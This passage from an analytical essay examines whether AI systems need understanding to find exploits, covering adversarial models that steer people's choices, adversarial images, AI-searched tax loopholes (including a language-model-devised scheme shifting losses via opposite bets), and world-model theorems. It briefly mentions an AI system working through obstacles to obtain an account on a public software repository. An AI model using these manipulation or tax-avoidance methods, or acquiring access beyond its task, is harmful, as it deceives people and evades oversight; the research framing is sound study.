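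In the two-choice game, the adversary changed these preferences after unrewarded choices, but George and colleagues detected no change after rewarded ones. After an unrewarded choice of one option, the preference moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, or from 44% to 75% in probability. In the go/no-go game, the response to the rare symbol reversed and the response to the common one became unstable. George and colleagues say the adversaries reshaped the whole pattern of decisions, but the two-choice results fit the narrower claim better.

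George and colleagues report that a person's initial preferences predict how far an adversary can shift those preferences, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. If this holds up, a manipulator could identify easy targets in advance, and an auditor could look for the same changes in a platform's records. But some of the correlation may be an artefact. If they measured susceptibility as the change from a person's initial preference, random error in the initial measurement would affect both quantities and make them look related.

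### Images that fool networks and people

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to the behaviour they wanted to change. Vision researchers have tested a cruder approach. They search for weaknesses in artificial networks and check whether people share them, using adversarial images, pictures with small changes calculated to make a network label a cat as a dog, for example.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), gave each of ten networks a layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. They then calculated changes to pictures that fooled all ten networks at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked which of two classes each picture belonged to. The changes were as large as 32 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so people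 could notice them.

People made more mistakes with these pictures than with pictures that had the same changes turned upside down, so the effect probably did not come from noise alone. When neither answer was right, for example when people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, they tended to pick the class that the researchers had aimed for. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment of this design, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down changes.

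Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller changes with no time limit. People saw two almost identical versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat. When the changes were at most 2 levels, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to calculate the changes agreed 85.3% of the time. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*).

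So some weaknesses do transfer to people from a simulator not fitted to human mistakes, but their effect shrinks from near-certain to barely measurable. The people still saw an omelette, and the changes influenced their answers only because the question gave them no other basis for choosing. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on individuals can still be reliable across a population. Among a million people with no preference, a 52% rate would mean 20,000 more choices than an even split. They did not test whether such changes can affect more consequential judgments, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

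### Searching a simulated tax code

Institutions follow written rules, which look easier to simulate than people. "We see the tax code as a calculator," researcher Jacob Rosen said in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, about a project called STEALTH. The project turned a simplified part of American partnership tax law into a program, then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for sequences of transactions that reduce tax.

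Its test case was iBOB, a scheme the authorities already knew about. A taxpayer controls several partnerships, one of which owns a hotel that has gained $80 in value. The taxpayer's entities trade a share of that partnership among themselves for a promissory note that nobody intends to pay. The trade raises the hotel's recorded cost to its market value, so selling the hotel produces almost no taxable gain.

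*Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of the program. The program found iBOB, but the vast majority of the schemes that saved as much tax were different and plainly absurd. In one, the taxpayer bought the hotel from their own partnership with a note they would never pay, then sold it. This loophole was spurious because it existed only where the programmers hadn't written a rule against it. Writing every missing rule would have been laborious, so Warner and colleagues penalised two suspicious kinds of transaction instead. The absurd schemes then almost disappeared, and iBOB turned up in nearly 20 of 100 searches. This worked because people could recognise the schemes as absurd, but a subtler error in the program's version of the law would have been harder to notice.

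A later version, *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), let the auditors' rules evolve alongside the schemes. When the auditors had no way to detect iBOB, 34% of searches found it. The researchers then added more layers of partnerships to look for new schemes, and the search found a variant of iBOB that they had already predicted. They left expert review and comparison with real tax returns for future work. A successor to the project, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), used language models as both the tax planner and the auditor. The planner found variants of iBOB that were more effective than the known ones, at least within the simulated network.

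In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles searched for ways to set up a multinational company under rules from several countries, which they had written as code. They compared plans that earned the same revenue in the same places. If the law treated such plans alike, their profits after tax would be nearly equal, so a sudden jump in profit between them suggests a loophole. The most profitable plans relied on two Dutch provisions that are part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. The loophole was real, but the researchers had built their demonstration around it, so the law they chose to code already included the provisions it depends on.

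*The AI Economist* (2020) describes a tax exploit that nobody had planned. Zheng, Trott and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated workers, who gather materials, trade and build houses, and a planner that sets their income tax. The workers learned to lower their tax by earning a lot in one tax period and little in the next. If the tax is 80% on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 50% on anything above that, a worker who earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one who earns 100 coins and then nothing pays 65. This works only when the rate falls as income rises. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, report that the planner's rates did fall this way, from as much as 80% on low incomes, although they were above 50% at every level.

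Real taxpayers also time their income to save tax, so the simulated workers rediscovered a known strategy. Zheng and colleagues tested the planner's tax policy, but not the workers' trick, on paid online participants. The policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as a leading formula from economics.

### Rules without a fixed answer

Fratrič and colleagues describe a tax calculation as a set of possible calculations that the legal community considers valid to different degrees. Testing an exploit on a copy of a program gives a definite result, but a tax scheme may not have one until a court rules on it. American courts can also disallow a series of transactions that has no purpose except saving tax, even if every step follows the written rules. A simulator of those rules would accept such a scheme, though a court might reject it.

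Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, doubt that translating the law into code will scale, because even a few sections take so much work. They gave language models the legal text instead. For each of 36 known schemes, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to devise a scheme of its own. A tax expert judged 11 of its 36 proposals workable. One appears to be new, because the researchers found nothing like it in court decisions or tax documents. It uses a pair of opposite financial bets and a shared fund to give the taxpayer most of the loss and other people most of the gain. No court has ruled on the scheme, so only the expert's judgement supports it so far.

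This is a better candidate for a new loophole than anything STEALTH or the AI Economist found, and finding it took only 36 proposals and no simulator. Checking the proposals was the expensive part. Tax lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour, and writing out each of the 36 known schemes took at least nine hours of expert work. A language model that could judge schemes reliably would be a cheap simulator of the law.

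Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this by asking several models whether each known scheme was viable, meaning it had a reasonable legal basis even if a court might reject it. They then changed one step in each scheme so that it would certainly fail, and asked again.

| Model | Known schemes accepted | Sabotaged schemes accepted | Factor by which acceptance raises the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 2.9 |
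| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 2.4 |

In the cost model, s is close to 1 here, but q is so high that a pass is very weak evidence. Random ideas might be easier to reject than the sabotaged schemes, which were close copies of real ones. Newer models may well do better. When asked whether the schemes were legally correct, the same models accepted none of the sabotaged ones, but that result doesn't give a fair value of q because the researchers had revised those schemes until the models rejected them all.

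### Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model can also play the people in a simulation. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they answered again two weeks later.

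Centaur (Binz and colleagues, 2025) is a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing models of human thinking did, and it could also predict choices after some changes to an experiment's story or structure. Other results are weaker. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of individual people and compared them with the originals in 19 new studies, where the correlation between their answers averaged only about 0.2.

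Even a model with a perfect score on such tests could still be wrong about unusual inputs, because the tests mostly cover ordinary questions and tasks. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people will accept a certain offer. A searcher then tries 10,000 strange ways of wording the offer and finds one that 95% of the simulated people accept. The wording might reveal a previously unnoticed weakness in people, or it might only confuse the language model. The adversarial images show how differently networks and people can respond to the same input.

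To find out whether a model's exploits work on people, one has to search against the model and then test the best exploit on new people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Park, Binz, Peng and their colleagues were testing prediction and did not do this. Of their three models, Centaur seems the most promising for such a test, because its data include the kinds of games in which adversaries have already succeeded.

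### People who change their behaviour

Tacchetti and colleagues describe another successful transfer from simulated players to real ones, in a game where people could pay into a common fund and a planner decided how to share out the proceeds. Researchers trained networks to imitate recorded players, including how they voted on different ways of sharing, then trained the planner to win the imitators' votes. With new groups of people, the planner's policy won more votes than a range of alternatives. These people had no reason to resist a policy they liked, but people who find that a policy exploits them have a reason to change their behavior.

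The economist Robert Lucas made a general form of this point, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. Economists had been estimating from past data how people respond to prices, taxes and interest rates, and using those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that people's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the patterns the economists had measured.

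In the trust game, for example, players in the recordings usually sent more after a generous repayment, and the selfish adversary exploited that. If people learned that generous partners often keep everything at the end, they would become wary of a generous start, but a model fitted to the old recordings would still predict trust.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a related problem with using machine learning to design policies. If the planner and the players adapt at similar speeds, the policy always suits how the players behaved in the past. They add that models which imitate individuals can miss sudden changes in a whole group, such as when enough people own a telephone that everyone else wants one.

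A searcher can try to build the target's reaction into the simulator, as Hemberg and colleagues did with their evolving auditors. iBOB eventually became the dominant scheme when the auditors could not detect it, but no scheme was profitable when they could detect every one that saved a lot of tax. To produce a lasting contest, the researchers made the auditors ignore one of four suspicious patterns at any time, and schemes and audits then rose and fell in turn. The outcome depended on what the researchers assumed auditors could detect, so to predict a real contest they would have had to know the real auditors' blind spots.

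### Using a loophole once

Someone who uses a loophole once, and quickly, may not need to predict how people will adapt. The adversaries in the laboratory games modeled how a player learns within a game, and that was enough because each game ended before it could matter what players would do after learning of the trick. A manipulator could also use the same trick once on each of a million people. Each person would be seeing it for the first time, so the model would stay accurate until word spread.

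Institutions can be slow to react as well. Companies used the Dutch sandwich for about two decades, even though it was notorious. A searcher who found a loophole like that could have profited from it for years without modeling how governments would respond.

The argument is weaker when the reaction decides whether the loophole worked. A tax scheme can look successful when the taxpayer files the return and fail years later, when an auditor or a court examines it. Using it only once doesn't help, since the authorities can still recover the tax from that one use and add a penalty. People can also react during the first attempt, by becoming suspicious of an offer that seems too good or by asking for advice. With only one real attempt, the searcher can't learn from such a failure, so the simulator has to predict these immediate reactions correctly even if it leaves out everything that happens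 later.

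## Whether exploit search in a simulator needs understanding

On the deflationary account, an AI system doesn't have to understand a target to exploit it, because enough blind attempts will find a way in. Making that many attempts on the real system is usually impractical. It may be practical in a simulator, but the results will carry over only if the simulator responds as the target would at the place where the loophole lies. The simulator must therefore contain correct information about the target, even if the search has none. This weakens the deflationary account, because that information may amount to the understanding that the search supposedly didn't need.

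### Where the knowledge sits

The dilemma doesn't arise with an exact copy, because a program can be copied without learning how it works. The researchers who trained an attacker against a copy of KataGo didn't know KataGo's weakness in advance. Successfully exploiting copied software is therefore not, by itself, evidence of understanding.

The number of attempts can be evidence, though. In the tax study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, an expert judged nearly a third of a language model's schemes workable. Random sequences of transactions would almost never succeed that often, so the model must have used some information about tax law. The smart-contract agents are harder to judge, because each of their few attempts could include many smaller trials.

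Engineers supply the knowledge in a hand-built simulator. The Sussex researchers worked out how their robot's sensors respond to nearby objects, and the evolutionary algorithm used their equations without having to discover them. But engineers can know every rule in a simulator and still miss what the rules allow in combination. OpenAI's programmers wrote the rule behind box surfing without foreseeing the trick, so nobody understood it before the search found it.

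A learned simulator is the hardest case for the deflationist, because the knowledge is in an AI system. Ha and Schmidhuber's network learned how fireballs move in Doom from recordings rather than from engineers. However, the controller that practised inside it was a separate and very small network. A deflationist can say the controller understood nothing, and an opponent can say the two networks together understood a little about fireballs. The division between simulator and controller is less clear in a language model that reads a contract and works out an attack, since the same network proposes the steps and predicts their results.

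### Trying things out in thought

The idea that a model can replace trial and error is much older than these systems. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. It lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one haphazardly and waiting to see if it collapses. Craik proposed that the nervous system is a calculating machine that can model outside events. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can anticipate events and compare alternatives before it acts, without always having to try them out.

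On this view, searching a model is a large part of thinking, which counts against the deflationist. But Craik's own example of a model, in a passage quoted on the blog Farnam Street, was a machine. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and reproduce the height of the tide. Few people would say that the machine understands tides. So Craik supports the claim that efficient search needs a model, but having a model may not be enough for understanding.

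The psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to the deflationary account in a 1960 paper on creative thought. He argued that people gain new knowledge by blind variation and selective retention, which means producing variants without knowing which will succeed and keeping those that do. In thinking, people generate the variants mentally and an inner selector takes the place of the environment, so they can reject a bad idea without suffering the consequences of acting on it.

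Campbell held that these inner selectors contain knowledge from earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell, makes the same point about practical problems. People have expectations about what will work, so they don't usually try things at random, but those expectations come from past successes and failures.

A simulator does the job of Campbell's inner selector, so the deflationist is right that the search is blind, and the opponent is right that the selector contains knowledge. If Campbell is right, everything people know is the stored results of trial and error. Even if the selector's knowledge is only that too, this gives no special reason to deny understanding to an AI system.

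Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute over Campbell's theory has lasted because neither side defined creativity or blindness. The paper describes an idea by how likely a person was to think of it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. In exploit search, a searcher can be blind when first generating a strategy, with no knowledge of whether it will work, and still be well informed by the time they try it on the target. By then the strategy has passed in the simulator, which in the earlier cost example raised its chance of working from one in a million to about one in 200.

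The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorted creatures by how they test their behaviour:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those that behave badly.
- Skinnerian creatures try actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, which works as long as no early mistake kills them.
- Popperian creatures preview actions internally, so that, in a phrase Dennett took from Karl Popper, their hypotheses die in their stead.
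- Gregorian creatures also use tools for thinking that others have made.

Dennett pointed out that a preview is useful only if the inner environment contains a lot of information about the outer one. An AI system that searches its own learned model resembles a Popperian creature. One that searches a physics engine is closer to a Gregorian creature, because it relies on knowledge that engineers built into a tool.

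Dennett also wrote about competence without comprehension, notably in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and natural selection produces good designs without understanding them. These cases support the deflationist's claim that impressive results don't require understanding. But Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many smaller competences. On that view, there is no sharp line between a search that merely works and a system that understands.

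### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it makes a single decision and still makes it well when conditions change. Its decisions under enough different changes reveal which variables affect its payoff, how those variables affect each other, and how strongly.

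The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 3 for getting wet. A good decision-maker carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one-third. An observer tells the agent that a machine will force rain on some share of days and leave the weather alone on the rest, then raises that share until the agent starts to carry an umbrella. If that happens at 20%, the natural chance of rain must be one-sixth, because 20% plus one-sixth of the remaining 80% is one-third. Similar changes to clouds or wind would show how they affect the rain.

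If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof requires the agent to know what has changed and to cope with a very large set of changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but entering a voucher changes what an online shop does next, so the theorem doesn't cover most exploits. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to such cases. They conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model.

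Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- For any goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

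The observer recovers the model by offering the agent bets, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent first pulls a red or blue lever, then presses the button ten times. It succeeds with the red lever if the door opens at most k times, and with the blue lever if the door opens more than k times. If the door opens on 30% of presses, "more than two" has a 62% chance and "at most three" has a 65% chance. A capable agent therefore pulls the blue lever when k is 2 and the red one when k is 3. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 30%.

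A less capable agent may change levers too early or too late, so the estimate can be wrong. If P is the true probability of a particular result, the theorem guarantees:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With a δ of 10% and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate of a 50% probability can be wrong by at most 7.5 percentage points. For a result that happens once in a thousand tries, the maximum error is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still treat a loophole that works once in a thousand tries as impossible.

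If a voucher always works twice, P is 1 and the formula allows no error, however rarely customers enter a voucher a second time. But the theorem assumes that the agent already does well at goals that involve entering the voucher twice, so it doesn't show that an agent with ordinary shopping skills must know about the loophole.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a random system with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the system's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

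The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent always chooses the action most likely to produce the desired result immediately, its choices show only which action is better. It would make the same choice whether two actions work 60% and 50% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't use such choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs a model for a one-step exploit, like entering a voucher again.

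*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one-half. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between betting on one success and betting on an unbroken run of failures. If a button works 10% of the time, the chance of 21 failures in a row is 10.9%, and the chance of 22 is 9.8%. A perfect agent will therefore prefer the run of failures when its length is 21 and the single success when it is 22, and the observer can work out the button's probability from that switch.

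Some details of this extension support the deflationist. In the proof for hidden states, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the bet is settled. Cifuentes notes that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned only observations, an agent whose observations were all identical could do perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent lost points for taking a long time.

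### Two deflationist replies

A deflationist can accept these theorems and still deny that a recoverable model amounts to understanding. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also criticise an older theorem by Conant and Ashby, often summarised as saying that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. That theorem defines a model so weakly that a controller could count as one even if it did the same thing in every state.

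A written list of correct answers to the bets would also encode the door's probability, but nobody would say the list understands doors. This objection holds when there are only a few bets. But even a system with two states and two actions has more than a trillion trillion goals that offer a choice between two sequences of ten subgoals, and an agent that handled all of them would have to work out its answers instead of looking them up. The original proof uses only a small subset of possible goals, however, so the theorem doesn't distinguish such an agent from a well-chosen list.

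A more serious reply is that exploiting a system once doesn't require general competence. The attacker that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, so it falls far short of the theorem's conditions and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A search may also produce only a fixed sequence of steps, like the combination to a safe. An accomplice can find the combination by trying every number on an identical safe, and a thief can then use it, without either of them knowing how the lock works.

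This reply is weaker for long exploits against live systems. Claude Mythos 5 had to overcome a series of obstacles to get an account on a public software repository, and a fixed sequence of actions would probably have failed at the first one. The more situations a policy has to handle, the more it resembles the general agents in the theorem, although it may need to be competent only in a small part of the world.

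### Good predictors that miss the mechanics

The theorems apply to agents that succeed at many goals, but a network can predict well without learning the underlying rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into a board of 1,000 rows and seven columns until it is full. A program that always allows all seven columns contains no information about the position, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

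The paper therefore uses two stricter tests. If two histories lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The paper applies these tests to the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Same-state score | Different-state score |
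|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random variations in distance | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest paths produced a valid route 99% of the time when it chose every turn itself. This fell to 66% when a program replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, and to 6% when the program replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still produced a valid route 51% of the time when the program replaced three-quarters of its turns. This suggests that a searcher who wants to simulate unusual actions should train the simulator on aimless as well as efficient behaviour. However, Beckmann and colleagues showed that failing such tests doesn't prove that a network has no map.

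The same paper tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on the same-state test. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so this result is mainly useful for showing that a model can answer correctly even when its reasoning is inconsistent.

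In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind those patterns and applied to other problems. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. Its predictions on new sequences accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

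They then trained the network further on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system. If it had already learned Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to work out the rest, but its predictions were poor.

Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, which doesn't include distance. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

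Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have kept the information they needed to predict moves and lost the rest. A learned simulator of a shop might likewise treat two situations as identical because ordinary customers never do anything that would reveal the difference.

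They also tested whether learning Othello helped networks learn new facts about boards from a few examples. A transformer trained on the game gave matching answers for identical boards 70% of the time, about the same as one not trained on it. It was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against the other's 0.84. Four other types of network did better at the first task and worse at the second after training on Othello.

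### Replies to the orbit experiment

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the extra training damaged the knowledge it was meant to test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal activity. In 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining on force examples. A linear formula using the network's inputs instead reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to predict.

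The force examples all came from systems with a star of the same mass. According to Internò and colleagues, training on such narrow data weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, the linear formula had an average error of 140%, because the network had never learned to predict the explosion well. Full retraining cut the error to 18% by teaching the network the task it was being tested on.

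This is good evidence that the orbit network contained more physics than it had seemed to, but it had not fully learned Newton's law. The formula recovered from its activity had an inverse-square term plus an unexplained remainder, and the average error in force was about 25%. The researchers also had to know the true forces in advance to fit their readout. Vafa and colleagues measured what the network could infer from new examples, whereas Internò and colleagues measured what information it contained. Both results could be right, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

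Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original network's design. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem to one planet per system and gave their network exact coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

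The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it could use. When it could use only two, the force could be calculated from the network's internal state with a linear formula that accounted for 99.9% of the force's variation. With 100 positions, this fell to about 90%, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be calculated almost perfectly. The network using 100 positions had learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. It also predicted distant positions more accurately, because using many points made it less sensitive to noise.

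For exploit search, the less accurate predictor might be the better simulator. When a spacecraft fires its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions no longer predicts its path, but a calculation from its current motion and the force on it can still work. Planetary orbits contain no such engine burns, so training on them does little to favour the force-based calculation. Liu and colleagues suggest that only the Newtonian model would generalise to radically new situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

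### Tests that would separate the views

None of these experiments started with a loophole that an AI system had found. Researchers with such a loophole could change the target and see how the system responds. In hide-and-seek, they could make the boxes larger, which shouldn't affect box surfing, or change the rules so that agents can't push themselves while off the ground, which should end it. A system that has learned the mechanism should keep surfing on larger boxes and give up once the rules change. One that has memorised a sequence of movements will probably fail with larger boxes and keep trying after the rules change.

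For a fair test, the system must be able to find out about the change, as the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem can. The researchers should also count how many new games it needs to adapt. Ten would suggest that it had kept something general, whereas 100 million would suggest that it was starting again. The Go results already come close to such a comparison, since a human expert could adapt the strategy to programs that the automated attacker rarely beat.

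Another test is whether a system can predict a loophole without data on similar cases. Researchers could train it on many shops, leave out every record of a customer entering a voucher twice, and then describe a new shop's rules and ask what a second entry would do. Half of the test shops should refuse the second entry, because otherwise a system that predicts a loophole everywhere would get a perfect score. In the tax study, for example, the models that accepted nearly all the known schemes also accepted many sabotaged ones. Researchers should also test a system with no training on shops, to show how much of the score comes from that training.

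The researchers could also ask the system what would close the loophole. They would make the suggested change, check that the exploit fails and that ordinary customers can still use the shop, and search again for close variants. A system that doesn't use language could choose from ten possible changes, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. If the system is a language model, the target should have invented, unfamiliar rules, because otherwise the model might repeat standard security advice. A change that didn't stop the variants wouldn't prove that the system lacked understanding, because KataGo's defenders knew how the ring attack worked and still couldn't train the program to resist every version of it.

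To find out whether the knowledge is in the system or the simulator, the researchers could repeat these tests without the simulator. If the system can still predict the effects of changes, it has learned something about the target itself. If it can do so only by running more simulated trials, the knowledge is mostly in the simulator. A full record of the original search would also show how many tries it took. If random search succeeds once in a million tries, it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding within ten, so a system that regularly succeeds within ten is not searching at random.

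### Disputes about the word and disputes about the facts

Two people could agree on the results of all these tests and still disagree about whether the system understood the target. One might require conscious insight or an ability to give reasons, while the other might accept any model that supports correct predictions under changed conditions. They could also disagree about whether the knowledge in a separate world model belongs to the agent that searches it. More experiments won't settle these disagreements, because they are about what the word "understanding" means.

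Other disagreements are about factual questions of what systems can do. These include how many attempts a system needs, whether a learned simulator can reveal a loophole that is missing from its recordings, whether an exploit still works after the target changes, and whether a system that has found one loophole finds the next one faster. A defender may be able to stop a memorised sequence with a small change to the target, but the same change may only briefly delay a system that has learned the mechanism.
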